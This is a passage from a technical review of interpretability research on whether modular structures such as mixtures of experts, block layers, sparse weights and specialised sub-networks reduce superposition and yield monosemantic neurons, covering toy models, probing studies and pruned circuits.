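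Qiu and colleagues found that structured layers improved faster with compute than dense ones on some tasks, such as fitting small colour photographs. This advantage mostly disappears in language modelling. *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices* (Potapczynski, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaced almost every matrix in GPT-2 models of up to 76 million parameters and compared their losses at equal training compute. Most of the differences arose because matrices did worse if they used the same weight several times, or if they had low rank and so discarded some of their input. Structures with neither property, including Monarch matrices, performed almost identically to dense ones.

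So block structure does little harm to performance if the blocks mix within each layer. The search didn't include plain block-diagonal matrices, which never mix their blocks and so would keep features apart.

### Adding a router

A mixture of experts combines blocks of neurons with a router. In a transformer, it replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. The router is usually a single matrix that gives every expert a score for the current token. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer outputs

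y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is a weight computed from its score, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Most designs also add a load-balancing loss, which stops the router from sending everything to a few favourites.

Every expert reads the whole residual stream and adds its output to all of it. If all the experts always ran and their outputs had fixed weights, the layer would be an ordinary dense MLP with its hidden neurons sorted into groups. The groups matter because the router determines which experts run on each input and how much weight their outputs get.

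Routing could reduce superposition. Suppose documents come in ten kinds, each with four features that never occur in the others, and the compute budget allows four neurons to run per document. An always-active layer of four neurons has to fit 40 features into four dimensions, so their average capacity is at most 1/10, and dividing those neurons into blocks doesn't help. With a router, the layer can have ten experts of four neurons each, one for each kind of document. Every feature then has its own neuron, but only four neurons run per document. Forty always-active neurons could also give every feature its own neuron, but they would need ten times the computation.

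The gain depends on which features occur together. A document that mixes two kinds of text needs two experts. Features common to all kinds of text, such as grammar, need either a copy in every expert or an expert that always runs. The experts also write to the same residual stream, so features that are separate inside them can overlap again in their outputs.

Routing improves performance. Potapczynski and colleagues replaced almost every matrix in a model with a set of 16 Monarch matrices, from which a router chooses 2. The resulting model matched dense models trained with 5.3 times as much compute, compared with 4.1 times for a standard mixture of experts.

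### A toy model of superposition across experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to a mixture of experts. Each of the E experts is a separate copy of that model, with its own bias and matrix Wᵉ, which maps n features to m dimensions. A router picks k experts, and the output is a weighted sum of their reconstructions.

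They measured how strongly each expert represents a feature by the length of the feature's direction in Wᵉ, and measured superposition by its squared overlaps with the expert's other features. They also computed each feature's capacity within each expert. For the whole model, they counted features per dimension as

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the expert's squared weights, roughly the number of features it represents, and pₑ is how much the model uses expert e. A value above 1 indicates superposition. (When Chaudhari and colleagues call a model "more monosemantic", they mean that its features overlap less, whether or not they line up with neurons.)

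In one comparison, a dense model with six dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, and a model with three two-dimensional experts represented 8. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other, although some within the same expert still did. In both models, the capacities added up to about six, the total number of dimensions in each.

A larger comparison used 100 features and 20 dimensions in total:

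| Model | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Mixture A | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Mixture B | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixture C | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The mixtures tended to stop at about one feature per dimension. The dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, but the gap narrowed with more experts. So at equal total size, the mixtures seem to have reduced superposition partly by representing fewer features. This comparison puts the mixtures at a disadvantage, because they used only a quarter or a fifth of their dimensions on each input.

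The trend across the mixtures may also depend on how Chaudhari and colleagues define pₑ. They describe it both as the probability that an expert is used, which adds up to k over all experts, and as the expert's average weight in the output, which adds up to 1. The three mixtures had k values of 1, 2 and 5. Under the second definition, dividing by k lowers the score for models with more active experts even if the experts are no different.

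Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the ratio of active to total experts explains superposition in these models better than the sparsity or importance of the features does. Their main evidence comes from tiny models with two or three features and one active expert. The dense versions switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. With two or three experts, the changes were more gradual and features usually overlapped less. But neither this experiment nor the larger comparison varied the ratio alone. In the tiny models, each added expert also added dimensions, so the total size rose as the ratio fell. In the larger comparison, the ratio stayed between 0.2 and 0.25.

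Initialisation also mattered. When the router started by sending particular features to particular experts, each expert tended to give dimensions to the most important features it had been assigned. When all features were equally important, the experts stored all of them in superposition, but the assigned ones overlapped somewhat less.

Even favourable starting weights left most of the superposition in place. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. With ordinary random starting weights, the experts averaged 0.7 features free of superposition, and 461 of the 1,000 had none. Starting weights that assigned features to experts raised the average only to 1.0, although each expert had room for ten.

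In principle, enough experts could remove superposition completely. If at most five of 100 features are ever on together, the layer could have one five-dimensional expert for every possible set of five. That would take about 75 million experts.

### Probing single neurons

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes on real language models. These are simple classifiers that predict whether a concept is present from the activations of a few neurons. They covered 58 concepts, such as verbs, digits, code comments and fractions in LaTeX (a typesetting language). If a probe is accurate with only one neuron, the concept probably has its own neuron. If accuracy improves a lot with more neurons, the network has probably spread the concept across several.

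Single-neuron probes did consistently better in experts than in dense MLPs, and the gap shrank as the probes used more neurons. In the closest comparison, between two models from the same family, probes did better in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, than in the dense OLMo-7B. Probes also did better in models that activated a smaller share of their experts.

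Two choices in the method favoured the experts. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result for each concept from any layer of a dense model or any expert of a mixture, which gave the mixtures many more chances to find a good neuron:

| Model | Active experts per layer | Places searched | Hidden neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 352,256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
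| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 3,670,016 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 4,718,592 |

They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. This can inflate their F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases the probe finds. A probe that always predicts that the concept is present scores 0.67 if half of the tokens contain it, but 0.95 if the router sends the expert tokens of which 90% contain it.

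Even if a one-neuron probe performs well, the neuron may also respond to other, rarer features. The results are therefore better evidence that experts contain some clean detectors than that most of their neurons are monosemantic.

### What the experts do

Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the passages where each had its largest effect on the residual stream. Most descriptions let another model recognise further passages of the same kind, usually with F1 scores above 0.8. Most experts had narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, completing chemical suffixes or continuing a phrase after "and". Few covered a broad domain like biology.

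To check the descriptions, the team took 30 of OLMoE's experts and wrote prompts on which each should promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to that word in its layer, or among the top eight. Only eight experts run per layer, so being among the top eight mostly shows that the router chose the right expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% if it had chosen eight of the 64 experts at random.

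Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, concluded nearly the opposite, partly from the same model. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 topics. The features of an expert with one coherent domain would all share a topic. Instead, each expert's features covered an average of 10.8 topics in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for randomly selected features. Experts are therefore more coherent than would be expected by chance, but each serves many unrelated purposes.

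Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, unrelated features can share an expert's neurons with less interference, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Second, load balancing may contribute. If a small training batch contains only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly over the experts splits each subject between them. The first reason implies that superposition within experts works against the neat division in the ten-document example.

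The two findings may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues described and tested experts on passages where those experts had their strongest effect, while Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router choose them. An expert could have one main task and many minor ones, as some of the failed descriptions suggest. For example, one OLMoE expert often completed "i.e.", but also completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle".

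Combinations of experts may be easier to interpret than single ones. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) grouped tokens in gpt-oss-20b by their path, meaning the top-ranked expert in each of nine consecutive layers. The individual experts were polysemantic, but the groups were coherent even across languages. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. But with 32 experts per layer there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one have to be alike in many ways. Studying paths also means giving up the original hope of studying one module at a time, because each path runs through nine layers.

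### Routing, width or sparse activity

Mixtures of experts have a router, usually have many more neurons than dense models, and activate only a few of those neurons for each token. Any of these differences could make neurons cleaner. For example, OLMoE has three times as many hidden neurons as OLMo-7B, so its advantage could come from the extra neurons instead of routing.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, observed that language models are more likely to have interpretable neurons when they are wide and few of their neurons are active. They used experts mainly to reduce the compute needed to train such a model. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside the experts so that many neurons are exactly zero. Its router tends to select experts that are likely to have few active neurons, which it estimates from their weights without running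 them.

Total width can't be the whole explanation. Mixtral has over three quarters as many hidden neurons as Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet its one-neuron probes did noticeably worse. Mixtral activates a quarter of its experts and Qwen3 a sixteenth, which suggests that sparse activity matters, but there were also 24 times as many experts to search in Qwen3. The number of experts mattered in image models too. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), one of 32 experts handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, experts came steadily closer to handling a single class.

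No one has compared routed experts with a dense model that has as many neurons as all the experts together and equally sparse activity. Until someone does, the most plausible explanation is that routing helps mainly by reducing the compute needed for a very wide, sparsely active layer.

### Very many small experts

If more experts make each one cleaner, an obvious step is to use a huge number of tiny ones. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 experts per layer. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, storing that many experts separately would take about 17 billion weights per layer. They instead built each expert from two halves. In one version, 512 first halves read the input, 512 second halves write the output, and every pairing counts as an expert, so each layer needs only about 34 million weights.

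The experts are therefore far from separate. Each first half has 16 neurons and belongs to 512 experts, so the layer has only 8,192 distinct hidden neurons. A second version divides each expert into left and right halves instead, and performed better. Park and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary Llama models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, using the average score on eight benchmarks:

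| Approximate size | Llama | Monet, left and right halves | Monet, first and second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 |
| 4 billion | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 |

Monet also took about 8% more computation than Llama at the middle size, even though groups of four layers shared their routing decisions. With separate routing in every layer, it took 29% more. Its sparse routing saves no computation, because the implementation runs all the halves for every token.

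The best evidence that Monet's experts are specialised comes from removing them. In a version trained on code, Park and colleagues deleted the experts that the router used mainly for Python, about 4% of the total. The share of Python problems the model solved within 100 attempts fell by 31 percentage points, while the average for five other languages fell by only 1. By a similar standard, they found no experts in OLMoE that specialised in one academic subject. But each deletion removed tens of thousands of experts at once, so the results show that different languages depend on different groups of experts, not that each expert has one meaning. The evidence for single experts consists of selected examples.

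A more recent design, *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), gives each layer 768 experts with eight hidden neurons each and runs 38 of them per token. Every expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates. No two experts in a layer share a coordinate, so they can't write over each other.

The experiment compared this design (MoWE) with a dense model and with a standard mixture that had the same number and size of experts. A language model described each output coordinate from passages where that coordinate was strongly active, then tested the description on new passages. The readability score is higher when a description fits its own coordinate better than it fits others.

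| | Dense | Standard mixture | MoWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.452 | 2.22 | 2.417 |
| Readability of coordinates | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Parameters (millions) | 103.5 | 363.7 | 274.2 |
| Operations per token (millions) | 133.2 | 137.8 | 133.4 |

The standard mixture's outputs were less readable than the dense model's, so routing alone did not produce clean coordinates. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who probed neurons inside the experts, before the model added the experts' outputs together. MoWE's outputs were much more readable, but it had little of the improvement in loss that routing can bring. Its perplexity was 11.2, compared with 9.2 for the standard mixture and 11.6 for the dense model.

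Sparse activity may again explain part of the result. Only 38 of MoWE's 768 output coordinates can be nonzero for a given token, while the other two models normally write to all of them. The coordinates also weren't fully monosemantic, since a sparse autoencoder trained on MoWE's outputs found features that scored slightly higher, at 0.556. The separation applies only to one layer's output, because attention and later layers can recombine the coordinates.

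## When separate groups of neurons take on separate functions

Penalties, blocks and routers all divide a network's weights into groups, but the groups don't necessarily take on separate functions. Whether they do also depends on how much information passes between them, how scarce neurons are and whether the task has separable parts. Even in a specialised group, a neuron may represent several variables. For a simple kind of network, researchers have worked out exactly when each neuron represents only one.

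### Two sub-networks that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman studied one of the simplest networks that could have modules. Their 2021 version had two recurrent sub-networks of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each and an adjustable number between them. Each sub-network saw one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each sub-network could therefore recognise its own digit and receive just one bit from the other sub-network, indicating whether that sub-network's digit was odd.

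They measured structural modularity by Q, the share of connections that lie inside the sub-networks minus the share expected if the connections were rearranged at random. If a fraction p of the possible connections between the sub-networks exists,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

This is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the sub-networks are completely separate.

Specialisation is harder to define, so they measured it in three ways. First, they froze all but the last weights of the trained network, retrained those to recognise a single digit, and compared how well each sub-network did on its own digit and on the other. This required a layer of only five neurons before the output, because without it even a sub-network with random recurrent weights passes on enough of the image for retrained output weights to do well. Second, they found the 5% of weights that best recognise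 a given digit and counted how many lie in each sub-network. Third, they fixed one digit, changed the other, and checked how similar each sub-network's activity stayed. For each measure, a sub-network that scores a for its own digit and b for the other has a specialisation of (a − b)/(a + b).

Specialisation appeared only when very few connections were left:

| Connections each way, out of 10,000 | Share of all connections inside sub-networks | Q | Specialisation |
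|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,760 | 85% | 0.35 | Little or none |
| About 1,100 | 90% | 0.40 | Begins to rise substantially by the weight count |
| 100 | 99% | 0.49 | Begins to rise by retraining and correlation |

This is probably because a hundred connections can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in the loss discourages a sub-network from using them to get information about both digits. This may help explain why switching off clusters in the networks of Golechha and colleagues revealed no extra specialisation. The comparison is loose, because their penalty left many small weights between clusters instead of a few large ones.

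### Scarce neurons, related inputs and timing

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with sub-networks of 25 neurons, which could do the task but had little spare capacity. They replaced the weight count with ablation and corrected all scores for chance. For example, if retrained weights give 95% accuracy on a sub-network's own digit and 40% on the other digit, with chance at 10%, the corrected scores are 0.94 and 0.33, and specialisation is the difference, 0.61. Specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4.

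They then varied the number of neurons, the number of connections between sub-networks, and the inputs. Having fewer neurons or fewer connections increased specialisation. When each sub-network saw only its own digit, the number of connections mattered most. When both saw both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons. The sub-networks divided the work at about the point where one of them could no longer recognise both digits.

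Specialisation also depended on the data. When the two digits were often the same, the sub-networks did not specialise, because recognising one digit already revealed much about the other. They specialised more when the inputs were letters drawn from two separate sets.

These measures miss some divisions of labour. In one design, each sub-network had its own output, and the more confident output was used as the answer. Often one sub-network ended up producing all the answers while the other supplied context. The sub-network producing the answers needed information about both digits, so it counted as unspecialised.

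Specialisation also changed while the network was running, so a single score taken at the end of a run would not show these changes. When well-connected sub-networks began to communicate, specialisation collapsed immediately and then stayed level. If the images were noisy, each time step brought new information and specialisation kept falling. If one digit appeared before the other, both sub-networks at first specialised in that digit.

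The effect of scarcity is a reason to doubt that modules will reduce superposition. Sub-networks specialised most when they had few neurons, which is also when features have the least room. A small module that handles only its own digit may well store that digit's features in superposition. Béna and Goodman did not measure overlap between features, but their results are consistent with superposition moving inside the modules rather than decreasing.

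### When a neuron carries only one variable

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) asked when each neuron ends up depending on at most one variable. They call such a code modular, but "monosemantic" describes it better here because it concerns single neurons rather than groups.

Their network encodes a list of variables s in neurons z and reconstructs it exactly:

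z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

Among all the networks that do this, they look for the one with the lowest cost:

average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The assumptions come from biology, where firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy. Artificial networks have close equivalents in the ReLU and weight decay.

A neuron's activity must be non-negative, so a neuron whose weighted sum can fall below zero needs a constant added to it, which uses energy on every input. If a neuron carries s₁ + s₂ and both variables can reach their minimum at the same time, the constant has to be large enough to offset both. If they never reach their minimum together, a smaller constant is enough, and mixing them in one neuron can save energy.

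Take two variables with a mean of 0 and a minimum of −1. A separate code uses the neurons s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. A mixed code rotates them by 45°, giving (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b, with b just large enough to avoid negative values. The weights cost the same in both codes, so only the activity differs:

| Data points (s₁, s₂) | Correlation | Cost of separate code | Cost of mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
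| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), equally likely | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) four times as likely as the others | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally likely | 0 | 3 | 2 |

For the four corners of the square, b has to be 1.41, and the separate code is more efficient. Correlating the variables doesn't change this, because every combination of extremes still occurs. In the last row, the variables are uncorrelated, but neither is ever at an extreme when the other is. There b can be as small as 0.71, and mixing is more efficient.

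The exact condition generalises this comparison. Let s̄ be the variables with their means subtracted, and flip signs where necessary so that each variable's minimum is no further from 0 than its maximum. In the cheapest code, every neuron carries at most one variable if and only if

(min w·s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes two or more variables. Here min is the lowest value in the data and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the data. The left side has the squared constant of a mixed neuron, plus a term for correlation, and the right side has the squared constants of the separate neurons that could replace it. With w = (1, 1), this gives 4 > 2 for the equally likely corners, which is true, and 1 > 2 for the last row, which is false. The strength of the weight penalty, λ, drops out, because separate neurons already minimise the cost of the weights.

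The condition can also be stated geometrically. The minima and correlations define an ellipse, and the code is monosemantic if this ellipse fits inside the outline that a rubber band would form if stretched around the data points. In the first and last rows, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the smaller diamond formed by the last four points. Data that include every corner always meet the condition.

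The mixed code in the last row is polysemantic without superposition, since its two directions are at right angles. The theory assumes exact reconstruction and more neurons than variables, so it covers only cases like this and doesn't predict what happens when features outnumber neurons. It does imply that with enough neurons, independent features should each be represented by a single neuron, however rare they are, even without modules.

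Exact reconstruction is a strong assumption too. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on the four corners, one of which appeared only 1% of the time. The neurons stayed monosemantic when training penalized errors heavily. With a weaker penalty, the network reconstructed the rare corner less accurately and mixed the variables.

### Tests in trained networks

In linear networks trained on many datasets, the condition correctly predicted which codes would be monosemantic, while a measure of statistical dependence did not. Removing one critical data point was enough to switch a network to a mixed code.

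Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern less exactly. In one task, an image of 9 × 9 pixels had a single pixel on, and a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, separate neurons carried the two answers. When Dorrell and colleagues removed one corner of the data (combinations in which both answers were near an extreme), some neurons began to carry both answers. Removing a single combination wasn't enough to cause this mixing. Removing combinations along the diagonals caused much less mixing than removing a corner, even though it also made the answers dependent on each other. Networks without the constraints had mixed neurons even before any data was removed.

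Recurrent networks that had to produce two waves gave a more surprising confirmation. Neurons mixed the waves when one frequency was double the other, because cos(2t) is always at its maximum when cos(t) is at its minimum. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the neurons kept the waves separate, because every combination of values eventually came up, at least approximately.

Another of their experiments shows how researchers could mistake a neuron that represents one feature for a polysemantic one. A network kept track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron carried the position of one object. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would think the neurons for the third carried a mix of those two positions. Some apparently polysemantic neurons may therefore respond to a single feature that nobody has thought to test for.

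Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extended the condition to inputs whose variables are already mixed, as they usually are after a network's first layer. If two variables arrive in overlapping directions, keeping the overlap lowers the weight penalty. This can mix a code that would otherwise be monosemantic, or in some cases make a code monosemantic that would otherwise be mixed. Penalising one layer could therefore lose some of its benefit if the layer before it can still mix features.

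The same paper shows that representing one variable with two neurons can be most efficient, with one neuron's activity rising as the variable increases and the other's falling. A single neuron is more efficient when a non-negative variable I is zero with probability greater than ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩. If the variable's nonzero values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens when it is nonzero less than 57% of the time. Rare features therefore need fewer neurons each than common ones, even when features don't share neurons.

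The input can also determine whether whole groups of neurons specialise. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) studied tasks including some where the right response to an input depends on the context. Specialised groups emerged without any constraint on the connections, but only when the input had few dimensions. Under other conditions, specialisation emerged in perpendicular subspaces of the activity instead.

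### Separate functions on shared neurons

No test that removes neurons would detect subspaces like these. Saha and colleagues therefore tried several types of map, looking for one that splits a layer's activity into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. The most restricted type, a permutation, only reorders the neurons. A rotation can also mix them but preserves all lengths and angles. A general invertible map can also stretch and shear the space, within a limit. Each type includes the one before it, so the most restricted type that works shows how the network has arranged the two functions.

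They trained each map so that a linear readout from each part could do that part's task. They then ran the network with one part set to zero at every time step. Their double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or 0 if the difference is negative.

For example, one set of networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue:

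| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The score is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so no score could be much above 0.37 here. Only the general map achieved this score, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

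In the networks trained on eleven tasks, the two unrelated tasks were responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. When the networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, instead of tanh, removing sets of neurons was already enough to separate the two:

| What was removed | tanh networks | softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
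| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the tanh networks, even a trained search for the best sets of neurons reached only 0.08. (The softplus score is slightly lower for the general map than for a rotation, although every rotation is also a general map, which shows that the search doesn't always find the best one.)

Dorrell and colleagues' theory may explain why the activation function matters. Unlike softplus, whose output is always positive, tanh can produce negative values, so it does not need a constant that increases the penalty for mixing. But the two functions also differ in other ways, and the theory assumes penalties on activity and weights.

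A flexible enough map might create a division that isn't there. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the motion and colour networks. The trained maps scored 0.26 on average, while random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. When they tried to separate two tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, no map scored above about 0.05. These results are good evidence that the divisions were already in the networks.

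Image models showed a similar pattern for content and style. In a transformer called Swin-Base, permutations barely separated the two, rotations separated them moderately, and general maps separated them strongly. But this test measured whether images with similar activity in a subspace shared the same content or style. It shows where information can be found, but not whether the model depends on it, because nothing was removed. In the motion and colour networks, for example, single directions predicted about three quarters of the variance in each variable, but removing one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

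### Moving a division or imposing one

If an ordinary network already keeps two functions in separate subspaces, training for modularity might only have to move those subspaces onto separate groups of neurons. If the functions aren't separable, the same training imposes a division that isn't in the task. The weights could look equally modular in both cases.

Functions are most likely to move into separate groups of neurons when the tasks share little computation and a rotation is enough to separate them. Non-negative activations and a penalty on activity help if the variables take all combinations of extreme values, because using separate neurons then requires the least activity anyway. The neighbouring layers must also be able to adapt, which is easier when training from scratch than when fine-tuning with arbitrary groups.

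A rotation leaves every overlap between features unchanged, so even if modular training gives each function its own neurons, it could leave the same amount of superposition.

If only a general linear map separates the functions, moving them onto separate neurons must change some of the overlaps between features. Suppose two features have directions 60° apart and overlap with no other features. Each has a capacity of 0.8. Giving each its own neuron raises both capacities to 1, which uses another 0.4 of a dimension in total. A layer with spare capacity can provide this, but in a full layer the other features would have to overlap more, or the network would have to drop some.

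An imposed division is more likely when tasks share computation, or when the penalty is so strong that dividing the weights matters more than performance. The network can then keep passing information between modules, as in the modular addition network where accuracy collapsed if any one of three modules was removed. It can also copy the shared computation into each module, which uses up neurons. Suppose two tasks need 20 features each and have 15 of them in common. An undivided layer of 30 neurons can represent all 25 distinct features without superposition. If the layer is split into two modules of 15 neurons, each module has to represent 20 features in superposition, with an average capacity of at most 3/4 per feature.

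Most real tasks probably fall between these cases. Even in the motion and colour networks, removing the remainder cut accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the two functions shared part of the network. Dividing such a network into two modules would mean copying the shared part or splitting it up. A third module for it might work better, but someone would have to know it was needed.

Running Saha and colleagues' test on an ordinary network before choosing modules could help researchers make that decision. A high score after a rotation would suggest that the network already has a division for the modules to follow. If every map scored near zero, researchers would have reason to expect the modules to impose a division, though the search might also have missed the right map.

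## Sparsity without modules as a comparison

Most methods that make a network modular also make it sparse. Clusterability penalties shrink the weights between groups, wiring penalties include an L1 term that removes weights everywhere, and routers leave most neurons inactive. Smaller circuits and cleaner neurons might therefore come from the sparsity rather than the modularity. Sparse networks without imposed modules help separate the two effects.

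### Specialised parts from an L1 penalty

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five calculations at once, including a + b, ab and a(a + b), where a and b are seven-digit binary numbers. The calculations shared three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons, and each had its own outputs. Training penalised the absolute size of the weights but did nothing to group the neurons.

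They estimated how much each calculation depended on each weight, to see whether groups formed anyway. Their score rises as each important weight in a layer comes to matter for one calculation instead of several. For the weights leading into the last layer of hidden neurons, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. These weights affect the outputs only through those neurons, so the neurons must have specialised too. The weights nearest the input stayed much less specialised. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, had much less effect.

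The specialised parts could work on their own. When Shi, Ouyang and Qian kept only the weights most important to one calculation, the network still did that calculation well but did worse on the others. They also fed the result of the addition part, together with a, into the multiplication part, which computed a(a + b) without retraining.

So an L1 penalty alone can produce functional modules, at least when the tasks are simple and have separate outputs. Because the score concerns whole calculations, it doesn't show whether features overlap among the neurons that perform each one.

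### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a much stricter limit to transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough, so training determined where the remaining connections went.

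They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a set level. To do this, they trained an on/off switch for every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Nodes that were off were fixed at their average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between the nodes that stayed on.

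Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. Some were small enough to follow completely. The quotation-mark circuit, for example, has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

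Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average. The full model made mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

Keeping fewer weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and made circuits smaller. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places for them.

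Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors work fastest on dense blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. The team also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Small circuits that are not modules

This training did not group the neurons, and the circuits are not modules in the structural sense. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Someone who studied these parts alone would miss most of what they do.

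Removing a circuit's nodes severely damaged its task. This is half of a double dissociation, which would also require other abilities to survive.

Gao and colleagues checked nodes from the quotation-mark circuit on the whole training distribution and found that only some were monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept was often spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The team suggests that a small amount of superposition may be useful to the network, or that removing it would require far wider models, with millions of neurons per layer instead of thousands.

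The cleaner nodes are only partly due to sparse weights. The models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each type of node. Some limit of this kind improved the results beyond what sparse weights achieved alone, but too strict a limit worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

A circuit can have fewer connections without having fewer nodes, as with pruning and clusterability penalties. In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment on three tasks in English and counted nodes instead of connections. On two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun, sparse models still had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

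But Drori also found that pruned circuits can misrepresent the model they come from. In the ordinary pronoun task, a sentence begins with "when", a name and an action, and the model has to continue with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. A model would not normally learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so a search can often find a combination that happens to give the desired output.

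Pruning could also change a node's role. One node had negative activations on female names in the pruned model, but positive activations on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In a third case, the full model used an attention head to attend to the earlier name, while the pruned model attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were nearly inactive on everything except names.

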